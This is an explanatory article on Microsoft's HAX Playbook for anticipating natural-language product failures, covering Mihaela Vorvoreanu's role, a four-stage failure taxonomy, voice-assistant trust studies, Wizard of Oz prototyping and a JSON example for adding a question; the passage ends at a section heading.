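# Mihaela Vorvoreanu and the HAX Playbook for anticipating natural language failures

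## Why the Playbook was built and what Vorvoreanu's part was

The HAX (Human-AI eXperience) Playbook is a free web tool from Microsoft for teams planning a natural-language system, which is a product that takes in or produces human language, such as a voice assistant, a chatbot or the text prediction on a phone keyboard. A team answers a few questions about its planned product, and the tool generates scenarios in which the product succeeds or fails with its users. The team can then work out how a user would recover from each failure and test the design with people before building the system.

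Suppose someone cooking with the extractor fan on asks a phone "how long to boil eggs". The speech recogniser produces "how long to broil legs", and the results are all about chicken. The search engine has worked properly on the words it received, but the user has nothing useful and may not know why. A designer who anticipated this could have let the user correct the transcript on screen or type the query instead. Microsoft's *New toolkit aims to help teams create responsible human-AI experiences*, the 2021 article that announced the tool, gives transcription errors and background noise as its two examples for a search feature with speech input.

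Mihaela Vorvoreanu, a Microsoft researcher who specialises in user experience (UX) and responsible AI, presented the Playbook to the public and co-led the larger project it belongs to. She did not help write the research paper behind the Playbook, but her co-leader, Saleema Amershi of Microsoft Research, did. Amershi's account of the reasoning that led to the tool is the easiest to follow.

### Errors that remain after the debugging

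In a 2020 episode of the Microsoft Research Podcast, more than a year before the Playbook's release, Amershi argued that some failures are inherent in AI and that teams should plan for them. An AI model is a simplification of the world, and its training algorithm optimizes for overall performance on new data, even when that reduces accuracy on some inputs.

Her example was a facial recognition system that controls access to an account. Its builders can tune it for precision (the share of admissions that go to the rightful owner) or for recall (the share of the owner's attempts that succeed). Requiring a closer match keeps out more strangers but also rejects the owner more often. A better model reduces both kinds of error but does not eliminate either. Amershi considered admitting a stranger much worse than rejecting the owner, so the team should set a strict threshold. It should also give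 rejected owners a way in that does not use facial recognition.

The Playbook grew out of that last recommendation. If some errors will survive debugging, the team needs a list of them so that it can design the interface around them. Amershi described planning for failure as "enumerating the common types of AI failures". She named false positives, false negatives, uncertain results and partly correct ones. She also included failures in the interaction between person and system, such as a doctor relying too heavily on clinical recommendations because he or she thinks the software is smarter than it is.

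Microsoft acknowledges on the *HAX Playbook* web page that a team can hardly anticipate everything that may go wrong between an AI system and real people before the system exists. It argues that the common types of failure are still foreseeable because models are simplifications of the world. This seems to support only part of the claim, since it shows that errors will occur but not which ones will recur in voice assistants or chatbots. To know that, a toolmaker needs experience of how such products have gone wrong. The Playbook sorts failures by the stage of the exchange at which they occur, and this scheme can only be as good as the experience behind it.

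According to Microsoft's *The HAX Toolkit story*, the company learned from working with AI teams that they often catch faults in human-AI interaction late in development, when fixing them typically costs more. Microsoft doesn't say how much more, but Amershi's account of how teams test their designs makes the claim easy to believe.

Designers of ordinary software can test an idea before any code exists. One established method is the Wizard of Oz test, in which a person secretly plays the unbuilt system while a volunteer uses it. Amershi said that this is hard to do for AI because the different ways an AI system will behave are hard to mimic. A human operator will tend to understand a mumbled request that a speech recogniser would garble. A team that cannot fake the system's behaviour has to wait for a working model before it can test its interface.

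Designers of AI systems also can't rely on consistency. Conventional guidance is to make software behave the same way each time so that people learn what to expect, but Amershi pointed out that AI systems can act differently in subtly different contexts or from one user to the next. A team can therefore learn rather little from one smooth demonstration about what its users will encounter.

### What 12 practitioners told the researchers

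The direct evidence that teams needed help comes from *Planning for Natural Language Failures with the AI Playbook* (Hong, Fourney and colleagues, 2021). The researchers interviewed 12 practitioners who worked on natural-language technologies at one large technology company. Microsoft's history of the toolkit refers to "12 UX practitioners" who gave input and feedback on the tool. These may well be the same people, since a chatbot designer fits both descriptions, but the researchers' wording is safer to use.

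The interviews confirmed that prototyping AI is difficult. They also showed that prototyping often didn't happen, and that when it did, it often covered only scenarios in which everything goes to plan. The researchers attributed this to a lack of tools and tight timelines.

In an idealised prototype of a voice assistant, the user would speak clearly, and the system would transcribe every word and return the right answer. Such a prototype can show whether people want the feature, but not what they do when the answer is wrong. The product's usefulness to them may depend on whether they try again, give up or fail to notice the error.

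Twelve people at one company are enough to show that the practice exists and how those involved explain it, but not how common it is across the industry. A small start-up or a supplier of hospital software might skip prototyping for quite different reasons, or might not skip it at all.

The two causes also call for different remedies. A research team can supply a missing tool, but the most it can do about a tight schedule is make the tool quick to use. Hong and colleagues therefore built and evaluated an "interactive and low-cost" tool meant to get teams thinking systematically about AI errors before deployment.

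Amershi had already answered the objection about time on the podcast. She said that teams know these problems will come and can reserve resources for them. She also said that she and her colleagues used to speak of responsible AI "issues" or "problems", but found that those words made the work a lower priority. She deliberately chose "failure" instead, because a company will not want to ship one, and the Playbook uses the word throughout.

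### Who wrote the paper and who led the toolkit

Matthew K. Hong, Adam Fourney, Derek DeBellis and Saleema Amershi wrote the paper and presented it at the 2021 CHI conference, an academic meeting on how people use computers. They called their tool the AI Playbook, and Microsoft offers it to the public as the HAX Playbook. Hong, the first author, has since become a senior research scientist at the Toyota Research Institute. He works on bringing a human-centred view to the design of AI technologies, according to the institute's *Dr. Matthew Hong*.

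When the HAX Toolkit, which includes the Playbook, came out in July 2021, Microsoft named Vorvoreanu and Amershi as its leaders. Vorvoreanu was then director of UX research and responsible AI education for Aether, Microsoft's advisory body on AI ethics and effects in engineering and research, which built the toolkit with Microsoft Research. Of the two, only Amershi, a senior principal research manager at Microsoft Research, also co-wrote the paper. The launch article credits Vorvoreanu with jointly leading the whole toolkit but not with any specific part in designing the Playbook, so she shouldn't be called its inventor.

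It does contain her own explanation of why a team would want the Playbook. She said that people may not know when an AI system can fail until it does, and that the Playbook lets a team "proactively and systematically explore what types of failures might occur". Her wording is close to that of the paper's abstract, and her argument is the same, that a team will otherwise discover these failures when the system is in use.

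Vorvoreanu continued to promote the toolkit publicly after its launch on July 19, 2021. Two days later, she and Amershi explained how and when to use each tool in *Create human-centered AI with the Human-AI eXperience (HAX) Toolkit webinar*. The webinar's premise was that many organisations that make AI report being unprepared for its risks and failures. It describes the Playbook more practically than the launch article does, as an interactive tool that generates test scenarios based on likely failures. The pair also gave a tutorial on the toolkit at that year's Microsoft Research Summit. The CHI conference's extended abstracts later included an item on the toolkit under her name alone, *Create Effective and Responsible AI User Experiences* (Vorvoreanu, 2023).

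### The rest of the HAX Toolkit

The Playbook covers natural language, while the other parts of the toolkit apply to AI products in general. Microsoft still describes the Playbook as a preview.

The oldest part is the Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction, 18 rules for how an AI product should behave towards its users, which Amershi and others published in 2019. They merged and revised around two hundred recommendations to produce the guidelines. In one round of checking, 49 design practitioners tried the guidelines out on 20 popular AI products. The guidelines are grouped by when they apply: at first use, during interaction, when the system is wrong, and over time. The first guideline is to make clear what the system can do.

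Teams that tried to follow the guidelines found that a rule about behaviour can affect what data to collect and how to train the model. It took less work to bring all the disciplines together early. The HAX Workbook, which Microsoft developed with more than 40 AI practitioners, is a discussion guide for that meeting, where the team produces a ranked list of guidelines to implement. Vorvoreanu said that it gives the different disciplines a common vocabulary, and insisted that they need to be in the same conversation. Priscila Angulo Lopez, a Microsoft data scientist, recalled that the workbook session was the only one where every discipline had discussed the model together. In that session, her team learned that a solution it already had in place would not solve the user's problem.

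The HAX Design Patterns are ready-made answers to recurring design problems. For instance, one way to satisfy the first guideline is to include a short introductory text that tells new users what the product can do. At launch, the 33 patterns covered only eight of the 18 guidelines. The searchable HAX Design Library contains the patterns and examples from real products, and Vorvoreanu hoped that outside designers would keep adding to it.

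Microsoft's *Hands-on tools for building effective human-AI experiences*, the toolkit's home page, suggests that newcomers learn the guidelines, plan with the workbook, design with the patterns, and then prototype. The Playbook belongs to the prototyping step, but teams can also pick single tools, so they can use it without going through the first three steps. It is most closely connected to the guidelines on what happens when the system is wrong. Those guidelines describe how a product should behave after an error, and the Playbook helps a team work out which errors to expect.

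### Vorvoreanu's work and views in 2026

Vorvoreanu has changed jobs since the launch. The Global Innovation Exchange's interview *Mihaela Vorvoreanu and Her Fight for Good AI* (May 2026) identifies her as a principal applied scientist at Microsoft. She also teaches on a master's degree in technology innovation at the University of Washington, which includes the Global Innovation Exchange. Microsoft's profile page still lists her earlier title, director at Aether. According to the page, she previously worked at Purdue University, where she created one of the first undergraduate programmes in user experience design.

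She told the interviewer that much of her work is understanding the people who build AI and their constraints, so that guidance and tools fit how they already work. The 12 interviews behind the Playbook followed the same principle. Those practitioners talked about tight timelines, and she made a related complaint about the industry. She said a carmaker could not leave out the steering wheel just because it was in a hurry, yet the need for speed somehow makes it acceptable to ship AI products that do not work properly.

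Vorvoreanu now sounds more skeptical of formal methods than one might expect from a leader of the HAX Toolkit. She observed that academics like elegant frameworks, but decisions in industry are so messy that the diagrams and processes come to "seem naive and disconnected". She would rather give her students values and practice in arguing for them among colleagues who disagree. Her concern applies to the Playbook, which is also a tidy process, because a list of failures changes a product only if someone argues for spending time on them. She did not single out the Playbook for criticism, and she described the toolkit as a way to help people think through how AI features should behave.

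Her priorities among those values have also changed. She had planned to open her syllabus with fairness, but decided to begin with human autonomy and agency. People happily give up some autonomy to a dishwasher, she said, but handing over critical thinking or ethical decisions might leave them less human. Her worry is that people will stop checking a system once it works well enough, which is closer to Amershi's example of the over-trusting doctor than to misheard search queries.

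Vorvoreanu tells companies that responsible AI is in their commercial interest, because a firm that harms too many of its customers will have nobody left to sell to. As she puts it, "Responsible AI is good AI." The argument is sound, but it gives a firm little reason to care about people who are not its customers. She also puts hope in organised groups of like-minded people and in regulation, which voters can influence. On some days she doubts that the fight for responsible AI can be won, but she is convinced that it is worth having.

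## The failures to look for, from activation to response

The Playbook's four stages are attention, perception, understanding and response. They come from earlier research on how people make themselves understood to one another.

### From human conversation to machine errors

Herbert Clark's chapter *Grounding*, in his book *Using Language* (1996), starts from a short exchange. Roger asks Nina whether she and her husband have a car. Nina isn't sure she heard the last phrase, so she asks "Have a car?" and answers no only after Roger confirms. Clark calls this grounding, or establishing something as common ground "well enough for current purposes". He describes a ladder of four levels. The listener has to attend to the speaker, identify the words, work out what the speaker means and then take up what the speaker proposes, which for Nina means answering a question. Her trouble was at the second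 level, and she had to clear it up before she could reach the fourth.

Paek and Horvitz (2000), in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, applied the ladder to computers that hold spoken conversations. They named the levels channel, signal, intention and conversation, and designed software that estimates at which level an exchange has failed. A fault at one level can look like a fault at another. For example, the language component may fail to interpret the speech recogniser's output because the user was talking to somebody else. The level also affects how the system should recover. A receptionist program can ask "You want a shuttle, right?", but if the sound was the likely problem, it can first say "I'm not sure if I heard you correctly", so that the user knows to speak more clearly instead of rephrasing.

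Hong and colleagues built on this work for the Playbook. Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* that Hong's team limited the scheme to natural-language failures and, drawing on their interviews with practitioners, renamed channel as attention, signal as perception, intention as understanding and conversation as response. The team also concentrated on failures that are either very common, or rare but have serious consequences. This is a sensible way to keep the list short, but a failure missing from the Playbook could still happen.

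The last new name, "response", changes the meaning somewhat. At Clark's top level, the listener considers a proposal and may turn it down. *Miscommunication and error handling*, a thesis chapter on spoken dialogue systems, questions whether a refusal is a failure of communication, since someone who declines to see a film because they have already seen it has understood the suggestion. "Response" is more useful for a product team because it covers the case where the system understood the request but did nothing or did the wrong thing.

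A broader objection is that theories of human dialogue often fit the errors of chat systems poorly. Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues raise it in *Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems*, where they combine such a theory with categories drawn from data. The objection seems weaker for voice assistants. They have to detect that someone is addressing them, turn sound into words, interpret the words and act, so the ladder roughly matches the order in which the software works.

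### Twelve ways for a voice assistant to fail

Baughan and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, adapted the classification to voice assistants and divided the four types into 12 failure sources. Their list is separate from the Playbook's, which also covers products without an activation phrase, such as text prediction, and selects failures based on a team's answers about its product. But the voice-assistant list defines every source and includes real examples from users of Alexa, Google Assistant, Siri and similar products.

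Attention failures are errors in when the assistant activates. In a missed trigger, the user addresses the assistant and it does not respond. For example, someone alone in a room asked for a ten-minute timer and got no response. In a spurious trigger, the assistant activates when nobody has addressed it. When a user on a conference call asked a coworker named Sherry to share her screen, the assistant offered to help. In a delayed trigger, the assistant activates too late to be useful. A driver who wanted the route to a national park had to ask again before getting an answer.

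In a perception failure, the assistant activates but captures the wrong input. The cause may be a noisy channel, meaning background noise. One user had to shout over children and a barking dog at a phone inches away. In overcapture, the assistant starts listening too early or stops too late, and takes in more than the user intended. One assistant that was asked to turn off the lights kept listening for so long that the user got up and turned them off. In truncation, the assistant misses the beginning or end of the request. In a transcription failure, it produces the wrong words, often ones that sound similar. Someone who asked for the temperature in Murrieta, California, got the temperature in Marietta, Georgia.

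Understanding failures occur when the assistant has captured the user's words correctly but doesn't interpret them as the user intended. With ambiguity, the assistant picks a reasonable meaning that isn't the user's. A user watching a fight asked how old Johnny Walker was and learned when the whisky company was founded. A misunderstanding leads to an action that is only partly right, such as playing a soundtrack of scary sounds instead of the theme from *Halloween*. With no understanding, the assistant can't match the request to any action. One parent's "wake up the twins" routine had worked before, but the assistant replied that it didn't know the command.

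Response failures come last, after the assistant has captured and understood the request. The assistant may take no action. When one user asked about a film's release date, the assistant's light spun and then switched off. The assistant may also take an incorrect action, which includes giving false information. One assistant told a user that a Taco Bell was open until 1 a.m., but the user drove there and found that it closed at 11:30 p.m.

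These examples come from an earlier generation of assistants, but newer ones still have trouble with the first stage. In *Omni-Life* (2026), a benchmark of real-time assistants, the assistant failed to control when to step in during 69% of completed sessions. It produced no output in 1,720 sessions that called for it to intervene.

### Diagnosing a failure from the bottom up

Baughan and colleagues classified each report by checking the four failure types in order and stopping at the first one that fit. They asked whether the assistant had activated properly, then whether it had captured the speech, then whether it had understood the request. They called the problem a response failure only if all three steps seemed to have worked. They then chose the source of the failure.

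The order matters because an early fault spoils what comes after it. Paek (2003), in *Toward a Taxonomy of Communication Errors*, explains this with Clark's term "upward causality": people can complete the four levels only from the bottom up. If each level is either settled or uncertain, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations, but only five make sense in human conversation. Either everything is settled, or uncertainty starts at one of the four levels and continues all the way up. Naming the lowest level with a problem therefore describes the whole pattern. Researchers still diagnose failures in much the same way. For *InteractiveWorld* (2026), a test environment for AI assistants, the researchers reviewed each failed run to find the earliest mistake that meaningfully caused the failure.

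One report in the dataset shows what the rule is good for. A user asked an assistant to multiply 54, 39, 33 and 22. The assistant cut the user off and answered that 54 times 39 times 33 is 69,498. The full calculation runs as follows:

- 54 × 39 = 2,106
- 2,106 × 33 = 69,498
- 69,498 × 22 = 1,528,956

The assistant's arithmetic is correct, but its answer is too small by a factor of 22. Checking the stages in order shows that the assistant activated, which rules out an attention failure, but stopped capturing speech before the last number. This is a perception failure, specifically truncation. A team that worked backwards from the wrong answer might record an incorrect action and send an engineer to look for a bug in a working calculator.

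The assistant can't easily catch this mistake itself. *Miscommunication and error handling* distinguishes a non-understanding, which the listener notices immediately, from a misunderstanding in the broad sense, where the listener has an interpretation and no reason to doubt it. A request to multiply three numbers is valid, so it gives the assistant no sign that anything is wrong. The user has to notice the problem, and can only do so if the product shows what it captured.

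In this case it did, because the reply repeated the three numbers. When a listener repeats a speaker's words, that is among the strongest evidence of what the listener took in. If the assistant had said only "69,498", a user who didn't already know the answer would have had little reason to question it. A live transcript on a screen would show the missing number even sooner.

Recovery should then take one short step. The user could say "times 22", and an assistant that kept the previous result would return 1,528,956. Otherwise the user has to repeat the whole request and may get cut off again. It also helps to let the user make the correction immediately. Paek describes a study of non-native speakers whose conversations broke down when they put off a clarification and came back to it later.

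Repeating every request would be tedious. People give each other more evidence of understanding when they are less certain or when a mistake would be more serious, and they weigh this against the effort. An assistant should probably repeat the numbers in a calculation or the destination of a trip, but not a request to turn off the lights.

Paek pointed out one limit of the bottom-up rule. Automated systems often consist of separate components, so one component can be uncertain without the others accounting for it, and errors can occur in combinations that human conversation rules out. Another limit is that the team records only one fault per failure under this rule. If the assistant had cut off the last number and multiplied the others wrongly, the team would log the truncation and might find the multiplication bug only after fixing the truncation.

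### What Baughan and colleagues collected

The 199 failures in the dataset came from 107 people in the United States who used voice assistants at least weekly. The researchers recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker tried to recall failures from three randomly chosen sources and described the request, the response, the setting and how often the failure happened. The researchers removed unclear and duplicate reports and reclassified any that workers had put in the wrong category.

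Two raters practised on 101 of the reports and reached 70% agreement in their final session. One researcher then classified the full set. With 12 sources to choose from, 70% is respectable, but it also shows that trained people will often disagree about the same report. For example, the researchers filed the barking-dog report under noisy channel, but the user also said that the assistant hadn't realised the request was over, which sounds like overcapture.

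Workers most often reported misunderstandings (38), missed triggers (25) and noisy channels (22), and least often reported truncation (7), overcapture (7) and delayed triggers (8). Because the researchers asked about every source equally often, these counts are closer to a measure of how many people could remember each failure than of how common it is in daily use. Workers said most of the failures they reported happened "rarely" (87) or "sometimes" (84).

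People are also more likely to remember failures they noticed. The Taco Bell error, for example, is in the dataset only because someone drove there. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied 100,000 chatbot conversations and found that in 79% of failures the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, though some of those users may have noticed and said nothing.

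The researchers also interviewed 12 voice assistant users. Nine mentioned transcription errors, while none recalled a missed or delayed trigger. Interviewees often stopped using the assistant for the task that had failed but kept using it for easier ones, such as playing music, and after a while they tried the failed task again. One whose assistant had confused names in the contact list placed the next couple of calls by hand before trying the assistant again. But when an assistant failed in another language, people stopped using it in that language altogether.

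### Which failures cost the most trust

For the survey, 268 people each read 12 scenarios, one for each source of failure. After each, they rated from 0 to 100% their confidence in the assistant's ability (it can generally respond accurately), benevolence (its design serves the user's commands) and integrity (it will not cause harm). The table gives the average ratings for ability and benevolence, ordered from the lowest ability rating to the highest.

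| Failure source | Type | Ability (%) | Benevolence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcapture | Perception | 38.5 | 47.0 |
| Missed trigger | Attention | 41.2 | 47.1 |
| Transcription | Perception | 42.3 | 51.0 |
| Misunderstanding | Understanding | 42.4 | 52.9 |
| No action | Response | 43.2 | 50.7 |
| Incorrect action | Response | 44.0 | 54.3 |
| No understanding | Understanding | 45.3 | 52.5 |
| Truncation | Perception | 48.7 | 58.1 |
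| Noisy channel | Perception | 49.2 | 57.9 |
| Delayed trigger | Attention | 49.3 | 55.6 |
| Spurious trigger | Attention | 57.9 | 64.2 |
| Ambiguity | Understanding | 62.6 | 67.9 |

Response failures did worst of the failure types, averaging 43.6% for ability, 52.5% for benevolence and 57.3% for integrity. But a team should set its priorities by the source of a failure, because each type can include very different cases. For example, missed and spurious triggers are both attention failures, but they differ by almost 17 points on ability.

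Baughan and colleagues think people particularly resent failures that waste their time, which would explain why overcapture and missed triggers rank lowest. People forgave ambiguity most easily and tended to blame themselves for it. Incorrect actions scored in the middle of the range on ability but had the lowest integrity score, 53.6%.

The survey had no scenario in which the assistant worked, so these figures rank the failures against each other but don't measure how much trust any of them destroyed. Participants were also reacting to written descriptions of someone else's bad experience. The result for overcapture depends on five scenarios drawn from only seven reports, so its exact position is less certain than the general pattern. On ability, only overcapture and missed triggers scored significantly below incorrect actions, and the result for missed triggers was borderline (p = 0.05).

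Missed triggers look like the best place for a voice assistant team to start. They damage trust nearly as much as overcapture, and more than three times as many reports described them. The ranking can also help with settings that trade one failure for another, like the threshold in Amershi's facial recognition example. Making activation more sensitive will cause more spurious triggers and fewer missed ones, and judging by these numbers, users would prefer that. But the survey may understate the harm to privacy when an assistant switches itself on, so there is a limit to how sensitive a team should make it. Waiting longer before closing the microphone would prevent some truncation but risks overcapture, which users dislike more. It may be better to keep the wait short and make it easy for users to add the missing words.

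The priorities change when more is at stake. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how far they would trust the assistant with three tasks. The averages were 3.29 for playing a song, 2.34 for texting a coworker and 1.56 for transferring money. Confidence in the assistant's ability was the strongest predictor of trust for every task. The researchers write that benevolence came second and integrity third for all three tasks, but in their regression results, integrity ranked ahead of benevolence for transferring money (0.030 against 0.017). A team building a payment assistant should therefore worry more about incorrect actions, which did the most damage to confidence in the assistant's integrity.

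Users' trust in an assistant is a poor guide to errors they never discover. Participants in the survey were told that the assistant had made a mistake, but a real user may believe a wrong answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people relied more on helpful language models than on unhelpful ones only if they learned after each conversation whether their answers were correct. Even knowing about such errors may not change people's trust. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said their trust was unchanged after experiences with hallucinations, or false statements made up by a language model, while 31% reported a significant loss. A team should give wrong answers high priority even if its users rarely complain about them.

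## Using the Playbook and adding to it

A session with the Playbook should turn a rough product idea into a list of failures, each with someone responsible for it. Microsoft says the team can share the generated scenarios or export them to its project-tracking software, but the team has to decide who attends the session and what happens to the list afterwards.

The example throughout is the cook who asked a phone how long to boil eggs, with the two failures Microsoft gives for spoken search, which are transcription errors and background noise. The team building the search feature is invented, and so are its answers, scenarios and decisions.

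### From a planned feature to a list of work

The team should meet while it can still change the design, and Microsoft (2022) recommends using the toolkit early in the design process. A Playbook session should include people from UX, AI, project management and engineering, as Microsoft suggests for the Workbook. In the recipe search example, the designer decides whether the screen has room for a transcript, but only the engineer knows whether the speech recogniser can provide a confidence score for each word. In Microsoft's launch article, the data science manager Justin Wagle says the Workbook helped his team discover where a search feature in a family safety app could go wrong.

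The team then answers the questions together. The software supports only questions with a single answer, so a feature that accepts both speech and typing may need two passes. In a later version of the tool, each answer makes the next question appear. According to Microsoft's developer instructions, authors can also make examples and tasks depend on earlier answers. A careless early answer could therefore hide a relevant failure. Suppose the designer assumes that cooks will tap a microphone button, but the engineer has planned an activation phrase, which the system could miss or detect by mistake. The team needs to settle the disagreement before it continues.

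Help cards give guidance on each choice, and the colour of a card's border shows how important it is. The team should read the cards before committing to an answer. A card for the speech option might recommend testing in the rooms where people will use the product, so the team would have to measure the noise in a kitchen.

Next, the team reviews the success and failure scenarios, rewrites them in terms of its own product and exports them to its tracking tool. Each one then needs an owner and either a design response or a test. The recipe team's list might look like this:

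| Scenario | What the cook experiences | Owner | Design response | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success: the recogniser produces "how long to boil eggs" | The first result gives a time | Product manager | None | See whether people find the time quickly |
| Transcription error: the recogniser produces "how long to broil legs" | Chicken recipes, with no explanation | Designer | Show the words above the results and let the cook edit them | Script the error and watch what people do |
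| Background noise: the fan drowns out the request and the recogniser produces nothing | A blank screen | Engineer | Tell the cook that the room is too loud and offer the keyboard | Play recordings made beside a running fan |

Both failures have persisted since 2021. Meta's *Voice Best Practices*, updated in March 2026, warns that speech recognition gets worse around traffic, crowds and machinery. Microsoft lists transcription errors from background noise, overlapping speech and accents among the limitations of Dragon Copilot, its assistant for drafting medical notes.

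An editable transcript lets someone looking at the screen detect and correct a transcription error, the two steps that *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024) describes. The transcript does not help a blind user or a cook watching the pan, so the phone might also need to read the query aloud.

The HAX Design Library can supply ideas at this point, such as the pattern "Disambiguate before acting", for which Microsoft's examples include Google Search. The recipe search could have the cook choose between "boil eggs" and "broil legs". This would help only when the recogniser rates both phrases as plausible, so the cook still needs the transcript.

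### Testing a failure before the system exists

In a Wizard of Oz test of the recipe search, a volunteer would stand in a kitchen and talk to a phone while a researcher in the next room listened and sent results to the screen. The team could learn what people ask for, how they phrase it and whether they like getting answers this way. It would learn much less about failures because, as Amershi described, an AI system is difficult to mimic.

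Yang, Cranshaw and colleagues, including Amershi, ran into this problem while designing writing assistance for a Word document editor (*Sketching NLP*, 2019). They wanted to see how people would react to realistic mistakes, but to produce them a human operator would have had to switch off common sense, which the team found extremely difficult to arrange.

Their first substitutes also failed. Hand-written rules and ready-made language models were too far behind the technology they hoped to use. They built simple models of their own, but these produced sentences so awkward that they overshadowed the rest of the experience.

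They had more success when they built the errors into the procedure instead of having someone act them out. To imitate partial understanding of a writer's text, they used a translation service to translate the text into another language and back into English. Choosing the service's second, third or fourth suggestion lost more of the meaning. For features that assess or categorise text, they scripted results based on the kinds of error a real system would be likely to make.

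Simulating text generation took several wizards at once. One wrote something on topic, another focused on fluency, another made the reply fit the surrounding text, and another added random words. The researchers combined these contributions and varied the weight of each to produce different kinds and degrees of error.

Scripting is simpler for the recipe search. The team could give each volunteer 20 cooking questions to ask and prepare a transcript for each question, with four of the transcripts garbled. The researcher sends the prepared transcript regardless of what the volunteer says. The team can watch whether people notice the wrong words, edit them, repeat themselves or give up.

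This kind of test can't show how often the finished product will fail, because the team chose the error rate. If the team garbles 4 of every 20 queries and volunteers abandon half of those, they abandon 4/20 × 1/2 = 10% of all queries. If the real recogniser garbles only 1 in 20, the figure falls to 1/20 × 1/2 = 2.5%. That assumes people react to rare errors as they do to frequent ones, but they might be less likely to notice rare ones.

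The script also needs realistic errors. A team can collect them by recording people beside a running extractor fan, playing the recordings to an existing speech recogniser and copying its mistakes into the script. This is much easier for a speech product than it was for Yang and colleagues, since the team can rent a recogniser. Microsoft's *Use cases for Speech to text* describes one that supports more than 140 combinations of language and region. The team can also use the recordings to roughly estimate the recogniser's error rate in that kitchen.

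A team building a product on a language model can now use the real model in a Wizard of Oz test. Gmeiner, Holstein and Martelaro did this in *Prototyping Multimodal GenAI Real-Time Agents with Counterfactual Replays and Hybrid Wizard-of-Oz* (2025) with SocraBot, an assistant that watches an engineer's screen, listens to the engineer talk and offers questions and suggestions. In their hybrid version of the test, GPT-4o wrote the messages and a human operator decided which ones to send to the user.

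The researchers replayed recordings of earlier sessions and generated new messages at chosen moments. They learned that one long set of instructions was too complex for the model to follow, so they split it up. Because a person in a recording can't react to a new message, they also needed sessions with live users. In those sessions, the system often misread what users were doing, so the researchers gave interpretation and message-writing separate prompts and let the operator override the system manually.

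The operator in a hybrid test also hides failures by holding back bad messages that a customer might have received. A team looking for failures should keep the rejected messages and let some of the harmless ones through to see how users recover.

### Adding a question about invented sources

Microsoft publishes the Playbook's code, and a team can add failures to it without much programming. Nearly all of the content is in two files in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. Survey.json holds the questions, and content.json holds the text that accompanies them. A separate software library, SurveyJS, displays the questions. To run the tool on its own computer, a team downloads the code and runs the commands npm install and npm start.

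In the project's README file, Microsoft limits each page of survey.json to one question, which must be a set of radio buttons, a drop-down list or a yes/no choice. Survey authors can write the file by hand or build it in SurveyJS's online editor and paste in the result.

Suppose a team is building a chatbot that may invent sources, by citing a book or article that doesn't exist. It could add this page to the list of pages in survey.json:

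```json
{
  "name": "sourcesPage",
  "elements": [
    {
      "type": "radiogroup",
      "name": "sources",
      "valueName": "sources",
      "title": "Where will the chatbot get the sources it cites?",
      "visibleIf": "{systemType} = 'chatbot'",
      "choices": [
        { "value": "model", "text": "The model writes them itself" },
        { "value": "search", "text": "From documents it has looked up" },
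        { "value": "none", "text": "It will not cite sources" }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The wording and names in the example are illustrative. The visibleIf line shows the question only to teams that have said they are building a chatbot. systemType stands for the survey's name for its product-type question, and the new question will stay hidden if the names don't match. The example includes both a valueName and a name because Microsoft's earlier instructions require a valueName for each question and its later ones require a name.

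The team then writes the accompanying text in content.json. A script in the repository can create a starter file with the right structure and empty spaces to fill in. The team should save that file under a new name and copy across only the part for the new question, because saving it over content.json would replace Microsoft's existing text with blanks. For the answer "The model writes them itself", the entries might be:

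| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Help card: name | Invented sources |
| Help card: details | A language model can write a convincing reference to a work that does not exist. |
| Task card: message | Plan for references that lead nowhere. |
| First task: name | Check before showing |
| First task: details | Look up each source and leave out any that the search does not find. |
| Second task: name | Test whether users notice |
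| Second task: details | Put one false reference in a scripted answer and see who tries to open it. |

The question also has its own instructions and a category, which the tool uses to group results at the end. A help card also has a level of importance, which sets its border colour. The team can attach a visibleIf rule to a single task, for instance to show a stricter check only when the chatbot is for doctors. The lookup in the first task would show that a source exists but not that it supports the chatbot's answer, so a careful author would add a third task to check that.

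Neither file runs the chatbot, and the tool only matches a team's answers to prewritten text. It will give the same two tasks to a team whose chatbot invents half its sources and to one whose chatbot invents one in a thousand. A team that chooses "It will not cite sources" will see neither task, even if the finished chatbot starts citing sources unprompted. A team can use the Playbook to decide what to check, but it has to examine its own model to find out how serious the problem is.

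### How a session goes wrong

When one discipline answers the questions alone, it tends to find out later that its design responses can't be built or that users don't want them. Yang's team came up with 19 ideas for writing assistance, but their colleagues in language technology considered none of them technically promising. Two of those colleagues told the designers, "You are really good at designing things we cannot build", and admitted that they made things users don't use. One early idea was to rephrase a passage in a more positive tone, which language models now do routinely, so the engineer who helps answer the questions needs up-to-date knowledge of what is feasible.

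A team can catch this early by having the designer and the engineer answer the questions separately and compare their lists. If only the engineer's list contains a missed trigger, they have different products in mind. Yang and colleagues eventually got their designers and technical staff talking by using a simple mock-up of a document that both could read in their own terms. Hong and colleagues saw similar potential in the Playbook as a boundary object, a shared tool that people from different professions can discuss, but this only works if more than one profession attends.

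A list that nobody owns is easy to spot in the tracking software because its scenarios have no assigned person or date and are still open when the product ships. Exporting the scenarios may make this worse, since the team can feel that it has dealt with a failure once it has filed it. For the recipe search, someone should agree to make the recordings for "background noise" before the meeting ends.

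Teams may also assume that the Playbook's list of failures is complete. A sign of this is that every failure in their tracker came from the Playbook and none from a user test, a support call or a colleague's hunch. *Planning for Mistakes* advises treating a machine-learned model as an unreliable component, because its specific mistakes are hard to anticipate. The hardest to foresee are "unknown unknowns", Moore et al.'s (2023) term for wrong predictions that a model makes with high confidence.

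The recipe search might transcribe the question correctly but put a page about quail eggs first, so the cook takes the eggs out far too early. Microsoft's two examples for spoken search would not have helped the team anticipate this failure, but a volunteer trying the search while cooking could reveal it. The team should then add the failure to its own copy of the Playbook, so that the next team planning a search feature sees it before building anything.

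## How well the Playbook works and where it falls short

A team that has worked through the Playbook has a list of possible failures and an owner for each. The published evidence doesn't settle whether people using the team's product then encounter fewer of those failures.

### What the 2021 evaluation supports

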